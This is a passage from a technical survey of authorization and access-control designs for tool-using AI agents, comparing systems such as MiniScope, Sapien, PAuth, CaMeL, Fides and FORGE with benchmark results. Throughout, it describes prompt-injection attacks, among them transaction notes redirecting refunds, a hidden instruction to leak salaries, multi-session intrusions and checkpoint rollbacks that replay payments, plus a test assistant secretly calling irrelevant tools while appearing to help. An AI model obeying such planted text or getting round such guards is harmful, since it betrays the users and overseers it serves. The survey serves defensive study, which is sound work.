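The permissions MiniScope selects are minimal only for the plan it receives, and that plan comes from an agent that may already have read hostile text. In one example, an email contains instructions to reply and then delete the message. MiniScope correctly determines that deletion requires full access to the mailbox, and the user has to notice that this is more than she asked for. If an attack needs no new scope, she gets no warning. For example, a scope for sending email covers every recipient, so it also allows a message to an attacker.

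A task can have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its solution is unique. Two sets can both be sufficient without either containing the other, and the choice between them then depends on the cost function. A cost function that counts the permitted functions gives permission to delete a mailbox the same weight as permission to list its folders.

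### Matching tools to a conversation

*Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (El Helou, Ryder and colleagues, 2026) describes Continuous Agent Semantic Authorization, a system developed at Cisco. Because people often explain what they want over several messages, the system works from the whole conversation. One language model reads the conversation and writes a short description of the task. A second receives this description with the name and description of the requested tool, and decides whether the tool suits the task. Five conventional checks run alongside, mainly to catch an application that alters a call after the model has proposed it, for example by replacing the destination account.

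The simplest test paired 935 single requests with relevant and irrelevant tools. The hardest test used longer conversations in which language models played a user and an assistant. The assistant either helped or followed a secret instruction to call an irrelevant tool while appearing to help.

| Model | Irrelevant tools permitted, single requests | Irrelevant tools permitted, longer conversations | Relevant tools refused, longer conversations |
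|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 10% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 13% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 20% | 2% |

Newer models might do better, but an error rate of 10% or more is too high for a guard that works alone, and El Helou and colleagues say the method is not yet sufficient for high-stakes use. The matcher also judges each tool separately, so in real tasks it may refuse a tool that seems irrelevant but prepares for the use of another. The tests avoided this problem by including only one tool per conversation.

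These error rates can't be compared directly with Progent's attack success rates or with MiniScope's count of unnecessary functions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### A refund to someone the policy cannot name

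Tiffany and colleagues' request to refund the person who sent the employee money last week is a hard test for these designs because only the transaction list identifies the recipient and the amount.

Unless the developer has decided to trust the transaction list, Conseca writes its policy too early to name the recipient, so the policy must either allow payments to anyone, perhaps up to some amount, or refuse the refund. MiniScope can request permission to make payments, but it can't limit that permission to this recipient. Cisco's matcher would match a payment tool to a refund regardless of who receives the money.

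Progent can add the recipient later in two ways. If the first policy allows no payments, adding one expands the policy, so someone has to approve the account. If the first policy allows a payment to anyone, the updating model can narrow it to the right person without approval. But if a note in the transaction list leads the model to narrow the rule to a thief's account, the solver accepts that too, because it can verify only that the update adds no permissions, not that the remaining permission is the right one.

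Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, come closest to solving the problem, with a system called PAuth that specifies how an argument must be calculated instead of what it must be. The user signs the request, and each service has its own language model translate it into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the part that determines the service's own call. For the refund, the bank's part might amount to:

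```
t = the incoming payment in list_transactions() dated last week
send_money(t.sender, t.amount)
```

Each service also signs its results, along with a record of how it produced them. When the agent proposes the refund, the bank verifies the signed transaction list, works out the recipient and amount itself, and compares them with the call. In the paper's own example, a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. The balance is $1,200, so Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. It asks her before accepting $301, or $300 to somebody else.

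In a test built on AgentDojo, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and stopped all 634 calls that had the wrong arguments, used the wrong tool or ignored a condition. But the design assumes that the request is unambiguous. If two people sent the employee money last week, her request doesn't specify who should get the refund. PAuth also has to ask the user when a value comes from free text, such as the third address in a contacts file, because no fixed calculation produces it. Every protected service must also run a language model and read the user's request.

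Some requests, such as an instruction to do the tasks listed on a web page, leave the choice of tools open. For these, Tiffany and colleagues let a Sapien policy contain a placeholder. After the agent fetches the page, Sapien generates the missing rules with access to the page's contents. The researchers argue that this respects the user's wishes because she chose to delegate the decision to the page. The approach also gives anyone who can edit the page some influence over the rules.

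### Fewer calls, in any order

A task-scoped policy that stays fixed during the task is stateless. It permits fewer kinds of calls than a general policy, but the agent can still make those calls in any order and any number of times. Suppose the policy for the paper supplier's invoice permits only reading the invoice and paying the supplier 180. The assistant can't open the salary file or pay a thief, but it can pay the supplier before reading the invoice, or pay ten times, for a total of 1,800.

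Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca checks each action without considering earlier ones, so an agent could, for example, flood inboxes with emails that would each be acceptable alone. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how a compromised agent could exploit this by predicting which policy Conseca will write and planning a series of harmless-looking actions that together achieve the attacker's goal.

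Progent's policy can change in response to tool results, which makes it stateful, but its rules test only the arguments of the current call. After the first payment, the model that updates the policy could propose withdrawing permission to pay, and the guard would apply that change automatically because it narrows the policy, but the model is not guaranteed to propose it.

Even a stateless task policy prevents many compositional violations, because a single task's policy must permit every call in the violation. The salary leak combined a call from the budget task with one from the contract task. When each task has its own policy, neither policy permits both calls. The leak becomes possible again if the employee asks for a single task that needs both, such as preparing the budget from the salary file and emailing the total to an outside auditor.

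The assistant can also send a colleague's salary to the partner if both tasks share a conversation. The permission to read the salary file ends with the budget task, but the salaries remain in the model's prompt. When the employee later asks the assistant to email the partner, it can include a salary without opening the file again. A developer can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each task, but the employee must then repeat any information the assistant still needs.

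### Whether to trust inferred intent

The main argument for inferring the task is that people can't write rules for every request in advance. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that a fixed rule will be too strict in some situations and too loose in others. El Helou and colleagues add that a conventional authorization server has no information about what the user asked for, so it may grant an agent access unrelated to the task.

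In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock accepts inferred intent as one input to a risk assessment but warns that "an attacker can shape that signal through the same text." He proposes task templates instead. For example, a person might specify once that a nightly accounting job may read three tables and post to one channel. Each run then receives only the permissions shared by the template, the person who started the job and the agent service. The agent can't negotiate for more during a run. If the logs contain no use of a permission, its owner can remove it from future runs.

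The strength of this objection depends on what the inferring model reads. Text in an email can't influence a Conseca policy, because the policy writer never receives it. Cisco's design is more exposed, since the model that describes the task may read earlier tool results, which an attacker may have written. The published tests don't measure this risk, because that model received only the conversation before the first tool call. Even a system that reads only the user's request is not completely safe because, as Zhu and colleagues note, users sometimes paste in text from web pages or customers without noticing the instructions it contains.

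Templates avoid these problems but suit recurring jobs better than the varied requests of an office worker. A template broad enough for everything the employee might ask would be much like the finance assistant's original three rules. The two approaches can be combined. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines a design in which a classifier of the current task operates alongside fixed limits for each role. If the classifier can only narrow those limits, an attacker who fools it still can't exceed them.

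## Rules that remember order, totals and earlier results

A fixed task policy can let the assistant read an invoice and pay it, but it cannot require the assistant to read the invoice first or stop it from paying twice. Enforcing either rule requires a record of earlier calls. Some access control systems kept records of earlier actions long before language models, and the best-known example comes from finance.

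### The Chinese Wall

An analyst who advises an oil company learns things that its competitors would like to know. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* presented a model for computer systems based on the financial industry's rule against such conflicts of interest. All files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. In their example, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B belong to one class and Bank-A to another.

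A new analyst may open any company's files. Once she opens files from either Oil Company-A or Oil Company-B, the system blocks her from the other's, but she can still read Bank-A's. To make these decisions, the system keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each file. Every entry starts as false and becomes true when that user opens that file.

Brewer and Nash compare this with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that gives people and files fixed security labels. Such labels could enforce the wall if someone assigned each analyst one company per class in advance. But if a colleague falls ill, management may want an analyst to take over his oil company. This is safe only if she has not yet opened her own oil company's files, and her label does not record whether she has.

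The wall also has to stop indirect leaks. An analyst with access to Oil Company-A and Bank-A could copy the oil company's plans into the bank's files, where a colleague who works on Bank-A and Oil Company-B would find them. The model therefore lets someone write to a company's files only if she cannot read any other company's confidential data. This rule is very strict, because an analyst who has read the files of two companies can write to neither. Brewer and Nash exempt information disguised so that readers cannot identify the company.

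They also warn that the system must keep one record for each human user. If it kept a separate record for each program, a user could open Oil Company-A's files with one program and Oil Company-B's with another. An employee with two agents could do the same unless the guard combines the agents' records.

### Attributes that change with use

An ABAC guard can enforce the Chinese Wall if one of the user's attributes lists the companies whose files she has opened. In 2004, Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, extended ABAC with attributes of this kind. They call an attribute immutable if only an administrator can change it, as with an employee's department. A mutable attribute changes as a result of access. One of their examples is a prepaid account for digital content such as e-books:

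allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ credit(s) ≥ value(o, r)

preUpdate: credit(s) = credit(s) − value(o, r)

Here s is the reader, o is the book, r is a right such as reading or printing, and value(o, r) is its price. The arrow makes having enough credit a necessary condition for access, so other rules can still refuse the request. The second line deducts the price when the system grants access.

The finance assistant's daily limit of 2,000 has the same form:

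allowed ⇒ paid_today + amount ≤ 2000

preUpdate: paid_today = paid_today + amount

The update makes the ABAC guard stateful, because its answer now depends on earlier payments.

Park and Sandhu allow updates before, during or after an access. A service that charges by the minute has to calculate the final cost afterwards, but a late update is risky for a spending limit. Suppose the department has spent 1,500 and two agents each propose a payment of 500 at the same moment. If the guard checks both payments before it updates the total, it allows both and the total reaches 2,500. The guard therefore has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. Park and Sandhu mention locks as one way to do this but leave the details to implementers.

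Usage control can also require an obligation, an action that somebody must perform before or during access, such as accepting a licence. The system can keep checking conditions during access and end it when they no longer hold. Such checks matter little for a payment that takes a second, but they could stop a shell command that runs for an hour.

Park, Zhang and Sandhu, in *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, express the Chinese Wall as a rule of this kind. Let co(o) be the company a file concerns and cl(o) its conflict class. The user's attributes accessedCo(s) and accessedCl(s) list the companies and classes she has already accessed. She may read the file if

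co(o) ∈ accessedCo(s) or cl(o) ∉ accessedCl(s),

and the system then adds the file's company and class to her lists. The same paper has a rule that whoever prepares a check may not issue it. The system enforces this by storing the preparer's identity as an attribute of the check. A company could use such a rule to prevent an agent from approving a payment it had drafted.

A mutable attribute is only as reliable as the software that updates it. *Concordat* counts an agent's tokens and tool calls itself, but it has no data on model prices, so the application has to report spending in dollars. Version 0.0.3 also let a run continue after its dollar budget had run out. The agent must not be able to change the total or the limit. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that adds up transfers and refuses one that would take the sum over a limit. Its test attacks include attempts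 by the agent to rewrite its own rules.

### Sequences of calls in Sapien

Attributes work well for totals. For a task with several steps, writing down the permitted sequence is more convenient. Sapien, the Google system by Tiffany and colleagues, does this with a language model that writes a policy for each task. As in Conseca, the model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation.

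A Sapien policy is a regular expression in which tool calls take the place of letters. The basic operators look like this with the finance assistant's tools:

```
read_file . send_money         read, then pay
send_money + send_email        one or the other
read_file*                     any number of times, or never

(read_file . send_money) || (list_transactions . send_email)
                               both sequences, with their steps
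                               interleaved in any order
```

The guard allows a call if the calls so far, followed by the new one, could begin a sequence that the expression describes. The first expression therefore blocks a payment if the file has not been read, and it also blocks a second payment. When a request contains independent jobs, the `||` operator saves the policy from having to list every possible order of their steps.

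A policy can also restrict a call's arguments, either by requiring a fixed value or by naming a predicate, a short Python function that receives the proposed value and returns true or false. The notation `@x` stores a call's arguments and result under the name `x` for later predicates to use. If the call can repeat, `x` becomes a list of all the results.

### The refund, step by step

These features make it possible to write a policy for the request to refund the person who sent the employee money last week:

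```
list_transactions@tx . send_money(recipient = PREDICATE(is_sender),
                                  amount = PREDICATE(is_amount))

def received_last_week():
    return [t for t in tx.result if t.incoming and last_week(t.date)]

def is_sender(value):
    return value in [t.sender for t in received_last_week()]

def is_amount(value):
    return value in [t.amount for t in received_last_week()]
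```

Sapien turns the expression into an automaton, a set of numbered states connected by permitted calls. In this one, the agent may list the transactions in state 0, make the refund in state 1, and do nothing more in state 2. Suppose the only incoming payment last week was 120 from Dana, and a note in the transaction list contains an instruction to send the refund to Eve.

| Trace | Proposed call | Decision | State afterwards |
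|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | `list_transactions()` | Allow | 1, with the list stored as `tx` |
| | `send_money(Dana, 120)` | Allow, since both predicates are true | 2 |
| Refused | `list_transactions()` | Allow | 1, with the list stored as `tx` |
| | `send_money(Eve, 120)` | Refuse, since Eve sent nothing last week | 1 |

A refusal does not change the state, and Sapien reports to the agent which argument failed and includes the predicate's code, so the agent can still pay Dana. After that payment, the guard refuses another payment because no call leads out of state 2. It would also refuse a payment proposed before the agent had listed the transactions.

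This policy has a weakness because each predicate checks only one argument. If Eve paid 1 into the account last week, her name passes the first predicate and Dana's 120 passes the second, so a hijacked agent could send Eve 120. PAuth avoids this by taking the recipient and the amount from the same transaction. A stricter Sapien policy could refuse refunds unless the list contained exactly one incoming payment from last week, but the employee would then have to specify whom she meant if there were more than one. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request produces a loose policy. If two people called Bob have written to the user, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either.

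Sometimes a call could belong to more than one part of the policy. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to answer a question from Bob. Both tasks start with a search of the inbox, and the policy does not restrict the search terms. After the first search, the guard keeps two hypotheses, that the search was for the invoice and that it was for Bob's question. Each has its own automaton state and stored results. When the agent proposes to forward a particular email, the predicate is true under only one hypothesis, and the guard discards the other. The guard refuses a call only when no remaining hypothesis permits it.

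Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), enforces rules about order while the model is generating a tool call, so the finished call already complies. Sapien instead checks finished calls, so it can work with any model, but the agent may need several attempts.

### Policies completed during the run

Sapien uses placeholders, which the paper calls `defer`, for requests such as doing the tasks on a web page that contains the user's to-do list. The first policy permits only fetching the page. If the page lists an invoice to forward and a summary to email to Alice, Sapien then adds rules that permit one forwarded message and one email, each to a fixed address.

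Ordinary code cannot check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, so a predicate may put a yes-or-no question to another language model. That model receives only the text it has to compare, such as the document and the proposed email, and not the whole trace. Hostile text in the document might still cause it to wrongly answer yes, but the agent could then send only the one email that the rest of the policy permits, to the recipient the policy names.

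### A test that assumes a hijacked agent

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien assuming that the attacker already controls the agent, so an attack counts as blocked only if no permitted sequence of calls achieves its goal.

The researchers also assumed that every yes-or-no question to a language model gets the answer the attacker wants, and that a placeholder filled from attacker-controlled text permits every call. They trusted only the model that writes the first policy and the placeholders it fills from clean text. For each attack, they checked whether the policy forbade a tool the attack needed, whether it permitted the benchmark's own attack sequence, and whether an adversarial agent that had read the policy could find a way to carry out the attack. They judged the remaining cases by hand.

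They ran the test on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks with over 600 tools. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so they wrote 212. For comparison, they had a model write a plain allowlist of tools for each task. The table shows the share of attacks blocked:

| Test | Attacks | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
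| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| 20 Toolathlon tasks, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks there need a tool that the user's task does not. The Toolathlon attacks mostly misuse tools the task requires. In one, the agent has to compile interview feedback in a file, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to a "strong hire". The allowlist has to permit writing to the file for the task, so it can't block the attacker's change.

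The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from memory. The allowlist does not limit arguments, so some of Sapien's advantage may come from requiring fixed values such as a file name, which a stateless rule could also do. Conseca's policies restrict arguments and would have been a closer match. Sapien's policy writer also gets a chance to correct its draft, and the allowlist's does not.

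Most of the remaining attacks, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on the meaning of text. Usually the agent was allowed to write a message or a file, and the harm was in the wording. In other cases, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document that the attacker controlled. One AgentDojo goal, which accounted for 36% of the successful attacks there, is only to make the agent output a certain sentence, so no guard on tool calls could stop it.

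In 16% of the successful Toolathlon attacks and 1.8% of those on AgentDojo, the policy was looser than necessary. For instance, some policies specified the directory the agent could write to but not the exact file. The other 16.1% on AgentDojo exploited read-only tools, which Sapien often leaves unrestricted so that the agent can explore.

Sapien's rules work best with tools that do one thing. A call to a payment tool includes the recipient and amount, but a call to a tool that runs any Python program includes only the program's text, and a predicate can't reliably determine what it will do. The researchers turned off such a tool in the Toolathlon tests. The guard also can't stop an agent from passing on information through the order or timing of permitted calls.

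### What Sapien costs

On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a guard, depending on the model. On the full set of Toolathlon tasks, the agent's success rate with Sapien was within 4% of its rate without a guard. In a smaller Toolathlon test, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

Failures often arose because the policy writer could not see the data. One predicate required a hotel named "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. Refusals were much rarer on AgentDojo (54 in 388 runs) but harder to overcome, because most of them blocked the one action the task required. Of the 20 AgentDojo tasks with a refusal, 11 failed.

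Sapien did better than the allowlist on Toolathlon even though its rules are more detailed. The allowlist could only permit a tool for every purpose or not at all, and it often left out sensitive tools that turned out to be necessary. Sapien could permit an email to one address. The agent also reads the policy before it starts, which seems to help it plan. On Toolathlon tasks that both the guarded and unguarded agents completed, the guarded agent needed 19.9% fewer model calls.

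The main drawback is the added time. Sapien took an average of 148 seconds to write a Toolathlon policy, compared with 28 seconds for an allowlist. The average task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with the allowlist and 548 with no guard. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time. A check in ordinary code took less than a millisecond. For the finance assistant, a one-minute delay would be acceptable before a large transfer but annoying before viewing the month's bills.

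### A limit on total disclosure

Disclosures can add up just as payments do. In the calendar task by Pandey and colleagues, Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit on total disclosure in 22 of 60 runs without a guard, in 20 with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, and in none with a guard that kept a running total.

The purpose guard had no measurable benefit in the experiment. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from 13.4 percentage points worse than no guard to 19.8 points better. This makes sense because every disclosure served the declared purpose and only the total was excessive. The guard with a running total reduced violations by 33.3 points compared with the purpose guard, with an interval from 21.1 to 45.9. It blocked nothing in two sets of 60 control runs, which is consistent with a true wrongful-blocking rate of up to 4.9% in each set.

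Pandey and colleagues regard the zero as confirmation that the guard works as designed. The more informative result is how often Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit without the guard. Gemma-4 never did, so a company could test one model, find no problem, and then switch to another that needs the guard.

Disclosure is harder to add up than money. Two payments of 500 make 1,000, but two messages about the same meeting may reveal little more than one. Someone has to decide what counts as a unit of information before a guard can total disclosures.

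### How long the guard should remember

A Sapien policy and its record last for only one task, so the policy cannot enforce a daily spending limit. Park and colleagues distinguish temporary attributes, which exist for a single use, from persistent ones, which last longer. A prepaid phone card needs both a temporary count of the minutes in the current call and a persistent balance. For the finance assistant, the employee's approval of a payment should expire once the payment goes through, but the spending total has to last all day.

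A record of what someone has read may need to last much longer. The analyst behind a Chinese Wall can't forget Oil Company-A's plans, and Brewer and Nash give no rule for clearing an entry in their table. An agent can forget, in a sense, because a new conversation can start without anything from the old one. The guard could then clear its record of what the agent had read, but only if the agent had not saved the information somewhere it can consult later, such as a file, a database or a long-term memory.

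Resetting the record too early lets an attacker split a goal across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Over many sessions, the attackers convinced an agent that it was doing authorized security testing, and it carried out roughly 80–90% of an intrusion.

Azarafrooz built two sets of 54 scenarios, some with attacks spread over several sessions and some harmless. In the second set, software had reworded messages to make individual sessions look less suspicious. When a language model judged each session separately, its detection rate was about half as high on the second set as on the first. The rate also fell by about half for a model that received the entire log at once, even though the log fitted easily into its context window. A detector that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments maintained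 its detection rate. The study used only Claude models and unrefined prompts, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. Giving a model more history did not solve the problem. A spending counter avoids this problem, but someone has to know in advance what it should count.

Memory can also disappear by accident. After an error, many agent frameworks can return an agent to a saved checkpoint, but this does not undo its payments. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then contacts a service that Bob controls. The service crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a point before the payment. The agent pays again with a new reference number, so the bank does not recognize the duplicate. In the paper's experiment with a simulated bank, all ten runs that restored a checkpoint led to a double payment, and none of the ten runs without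 a restore did.

They also restored permissions that an agent had already used. In their scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the token and has it delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature. When the server kept its own list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

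A guard therefore has to store its record where restoring a checkpoint cannot overwrite it. Otherwise the daily total returns to its earlier value along with the agent. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent and having a language model compare new calls with the log after a restore, but they have not yet built this. The record also has to cover all the agents that share a limit. In ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, agents share a budget, so a call that the user authorized once can run only once, whichever agent makes it.

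A guard that keeps a record of past activity for longer may block more legitimate work. *PlanTwin* (2026) describes a system that limits how much information about each item of local data it discloses to a cloud-based planning model. When the limits applied across 58 consecutive tasks instead of resetting for each one, the average score for planning quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. But on coding tasks, which used the same items repeatedly, it fell from 0.753 to 0.520 as the system reached the limits and withheld information.

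Brewer and Nash found a similar problem with staffing. If a conflict class contains five car manufacturers, a firm needs at least five analysts to cover them, and more if two analysts open the same manufacturer's files. A firm can start another agent more easily than hire another analyst, but the separation fails if the new agent shares a memory with the old one or if both report to the same employee.

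## Rules that follow where data came from

A guard that records only which files the assistant has opened, as the Chinese Wall does, has to block every later email to stop the salary leak, even one about delivery dates. To tell harmless emails from leaks, the guard needs each email's provenance, the record of which sources may have influenced a value or a tool call. Most systems record provenance by attaching a label to each piece of data and copying it to whatever the agent derives from that data, a technique known as taint tracking or information-flow control.

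### Labels for secrecy and trust

In the 1973 Bell-LaPadula model, the fixed labels are secrecy levels such as unclassified, secret and top secret. A program may not read anything above its level ("no read up") or send anything to a recipient below it ("no write down"). *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested these rules on an agent that had to summarize a document containing a hidden instruction to email top-secret merger plans to an outsider. With top-secret clearance, the agent could read the plans, but the guard refused all nine of its attempts to email the outsider. The plans did not appear in the agent's list of files when it had only secret clearance.

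The rules are easy to enforce but very strict. If the finance assistant has clearance for salaries, it can't email an outside partner about anything.

The Biba model applies the same idea to integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted, and reverses the direction of the rules. A program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy. An agent that reads outsiders' invoices would constantly break the reading rule, so newer systems usually let the agent read anything and lower its trust label when it reads less trustworthy data.

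Fides, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, gives each piece of data both kinds of label. The secrecy label can be a list of permitted readers instead of a level. Suppose a partner has sent the employee a project proposal:

| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
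| The salary file | Trusted | Purchasing |
| The partner's proposal | Untrusted | Purchasing and the partner |
| Text based on both files | Untrusted | Purchasing |

Text is trusted only if all its sources are, and its readers are the people who may read every source:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels in two rules. A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to make it. The assistant may send a message if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it, or if every recipient is allowed to read all the data in it. The employee can therefore still send a secret on purpose, for example to an auditor, provided the assistant has read nothing untrusted.

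### How labels spread through the context

The simplest way to track labels is to keep one for the model's entire context. Suppose the assistant reads both files and then writes an email:

1. The context starts with the employee's request, so its label is "trusted, anyone".
2. The assistant reads the salary file, and the label becomes "trusted, Purchasing".
3. It reads the proposal, and the label becomes "untrusted, Purchasing".
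4. The email has the same label, including its recipient and every word of its text.

The label can only become more restrictive as the run continues. In an ordinary program, a tracker can follow a value from one variable to the next and label only the variables it reaches. A language model computes each word from its whole context, so a sentence in the proposal may have influenced an email about delivery dates. Costa and colleagues therefore assume that everything in the context influenced everything the model writes. This assumption is safe, but it means that much harmless text is labeled secret or untrusted.

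In a less cautious approach, software estimates which messages influenced an answer, and the model writes the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer then needs only the labels of those messages. Fides instead tries to keep data with restrictive labels out of the context.

### One email under four designs

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to compare the proposal with the salary file, tell her whether the department can afford the project, and email the partner to say she will reply on Friday. The proposal contains a hidden instruction to add a colleague's salary to the email. Ideally, the guard would allow an email that says "We will reply on Friday" but refuse it if the salary were added.

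**SEAgent**, the system by Ji and colleagues, keeps a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases in a run. When the assistant calls a tool, the guard adds an edge from the assistant to the tool, and when the tool returns a result, it adds an edge back. Each tool has five fixed labels, which include the sensitivity of its operation and the privacy of its results. Before a call runs, the guard looks for a path in the graph that matches a rule. This one is a slightly reworded version of a rule that Ji and colleagues used:

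```
Goal deny
Path tool:$Source -> * -> tool:send_email
Rule Source.sensitivity=="HIGH" AND Source.privacy=="PERSONAL"
```

If `read_file` has these two labels, a path leads from it through the assistant to `send_email`, and the guard blocks the email. It blocks the harmless version too, because the rule does not check what the email contains. Another problem is that the labels belong to tools, and the assistant opens both files with the same tool. Rules can also test a call's arguments, so the company could limit this rule to file names containing "salaries", but it would then miss a copy with a different name.

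**FORGE**, the system by Palumbo and colleagues, records individual events, such as a message or a tool's result, and which earlier events each one may depend on. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language from database research in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
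HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The proposal is untrusted input, so it is tainted. The model's next message depends on the proposal, so that message and the email it requests are tainted too. By the same reasoning, the email is secret because the salary file is secret. The email goes to an outsider, so all three conditions in the last line hold and the guard refuses it.

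The second and fourth rules are recursive, so they can follow a chain of any length. If the assistant passes the salaries to a helper agent that sends the email, the email still depends on the salary file. But FORGE treats a model's message as depending on everything in the model's prompt, so this policy also blocks the harmless email. Unlike SEAgent's rule, the policy allows the email if the assistant has read only the salary file.

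**CaMeL**, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps both files away from the model that decides what to do. That model sees only the user's request and writes a program, which might look like this:

```
salaries = read_file("salaries.xlsx")
proposal = read_file("proposal.pdf")
answer   = ask_reader("Can we afford this?", salaries, proposal)
send_email(partner, "We will reply on Friday")
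```

A separate model without access to tools answers the question in the third line. The hidden instruction may corrupt `answer`, but it can't add a line to the program. CaMeL tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. The text of the email comes from the employee's request, so the email can go out. If the program put `answer` into the email, its tags would show that it came partly from the salary file, and a policy could refuse the call.

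This design's main weakness is that untrusted text can still supply a false value. Ji and colleagues asked a CaMeL agent to let the owner's daughter into a house and said her ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. The agent made the right calls in the right order but gave the attacker access.

**Fides** determines at run time what to hide from the model. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context's, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have an isolated second model answer a question about it, or open it, which adds the variable's label to the context.

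If the isolated model can answer only yes or no, a policy can let the main model see the answer even when the source is untrusted, because one word is very unlikely to contain a working injection. Costa and colleagues use this to handle meeting requests. The isolated model first checks whether any of three emails contains a request. If the answer is yes, it extracts the details into a second variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without seeing them.

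With Kolluri and colleagues' rule for outgoing messages, the four designs treat the employee's request as follows:

| Design | "We will reply on Friday" | The same email with a salary added |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | Refuses | Refuses |
| FORGE, with the rules above | Refuses | Refuses |
| CaMeL | Allows | The planning model never reads the instruction |
| Fides | Allows, unless the model has opened both files | The model never reads the instruction if the proposal stays closed; otherwise refuses |

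### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

On AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues found that attacks succeeded in 39.14% of cases without a guard and in none with SEAgent. They also extended InjecAgent with instructions planted in a database that the agent searches. Those attacks succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases without a guard, depending on the type of harm, and in none with SEAgent. The rules suit these tests unusually well. For example, every data theft in InjecAgent ends with an email, and one of the rules blocks emails after the agent has read sensitive personal data.

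Ji and colleagues did not report how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completed. On 214 tasks from another benchmark, API-Bank, it made about as many correct calls as an unguarded agent. It wrongly blocked two of the tasks that needed more than two tools (5.13%) and none of those that needed one or two. In both blocked tasks, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled untrusted, and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker could then use it to reach the same tools. Their test with several cooperating agents ran without the security rules, so it does not measure how the rules affect legitimate tasks.

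Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, running the full set of tasks and attacks five times. Besides the rules above, they wrote a more detailed provenance policy that checks individual arguments. Under this policy, an agent that has read untrusted text may still send an email if the user asked for one and the address comes from the request or from trusted records. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy identifies that file from the file list and permits only its deletion.

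In the main comparison, every agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

| Guard, in addition to the reminder | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| List of tools chosen for the task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Fides's label rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

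Both label-based guards stopped nearly every attack. Most of the few attacks that the benchmark counted as successful were attempts the guards had blocked. The rest only required the agent to recommend a certain hotel in its answer, which takes no tool call.

Agents completed almost twice as many clean tasks under the provenance policy as under Fides's rules, but Palumbo and colleagues applied Fides's rules to AgentDojo's standard agent, which can't hide data in variables. The comparison therefore shows the effect of using a single label for the whole context and isn't a fair test of Fides as a whole. The provenance policy also gives up some protection, because its published rules check the recipient of an email but not the text. They would stop an email to a stranger, but apparently wouldn't stop someone's salary from being added to an email to the partner the employee named.

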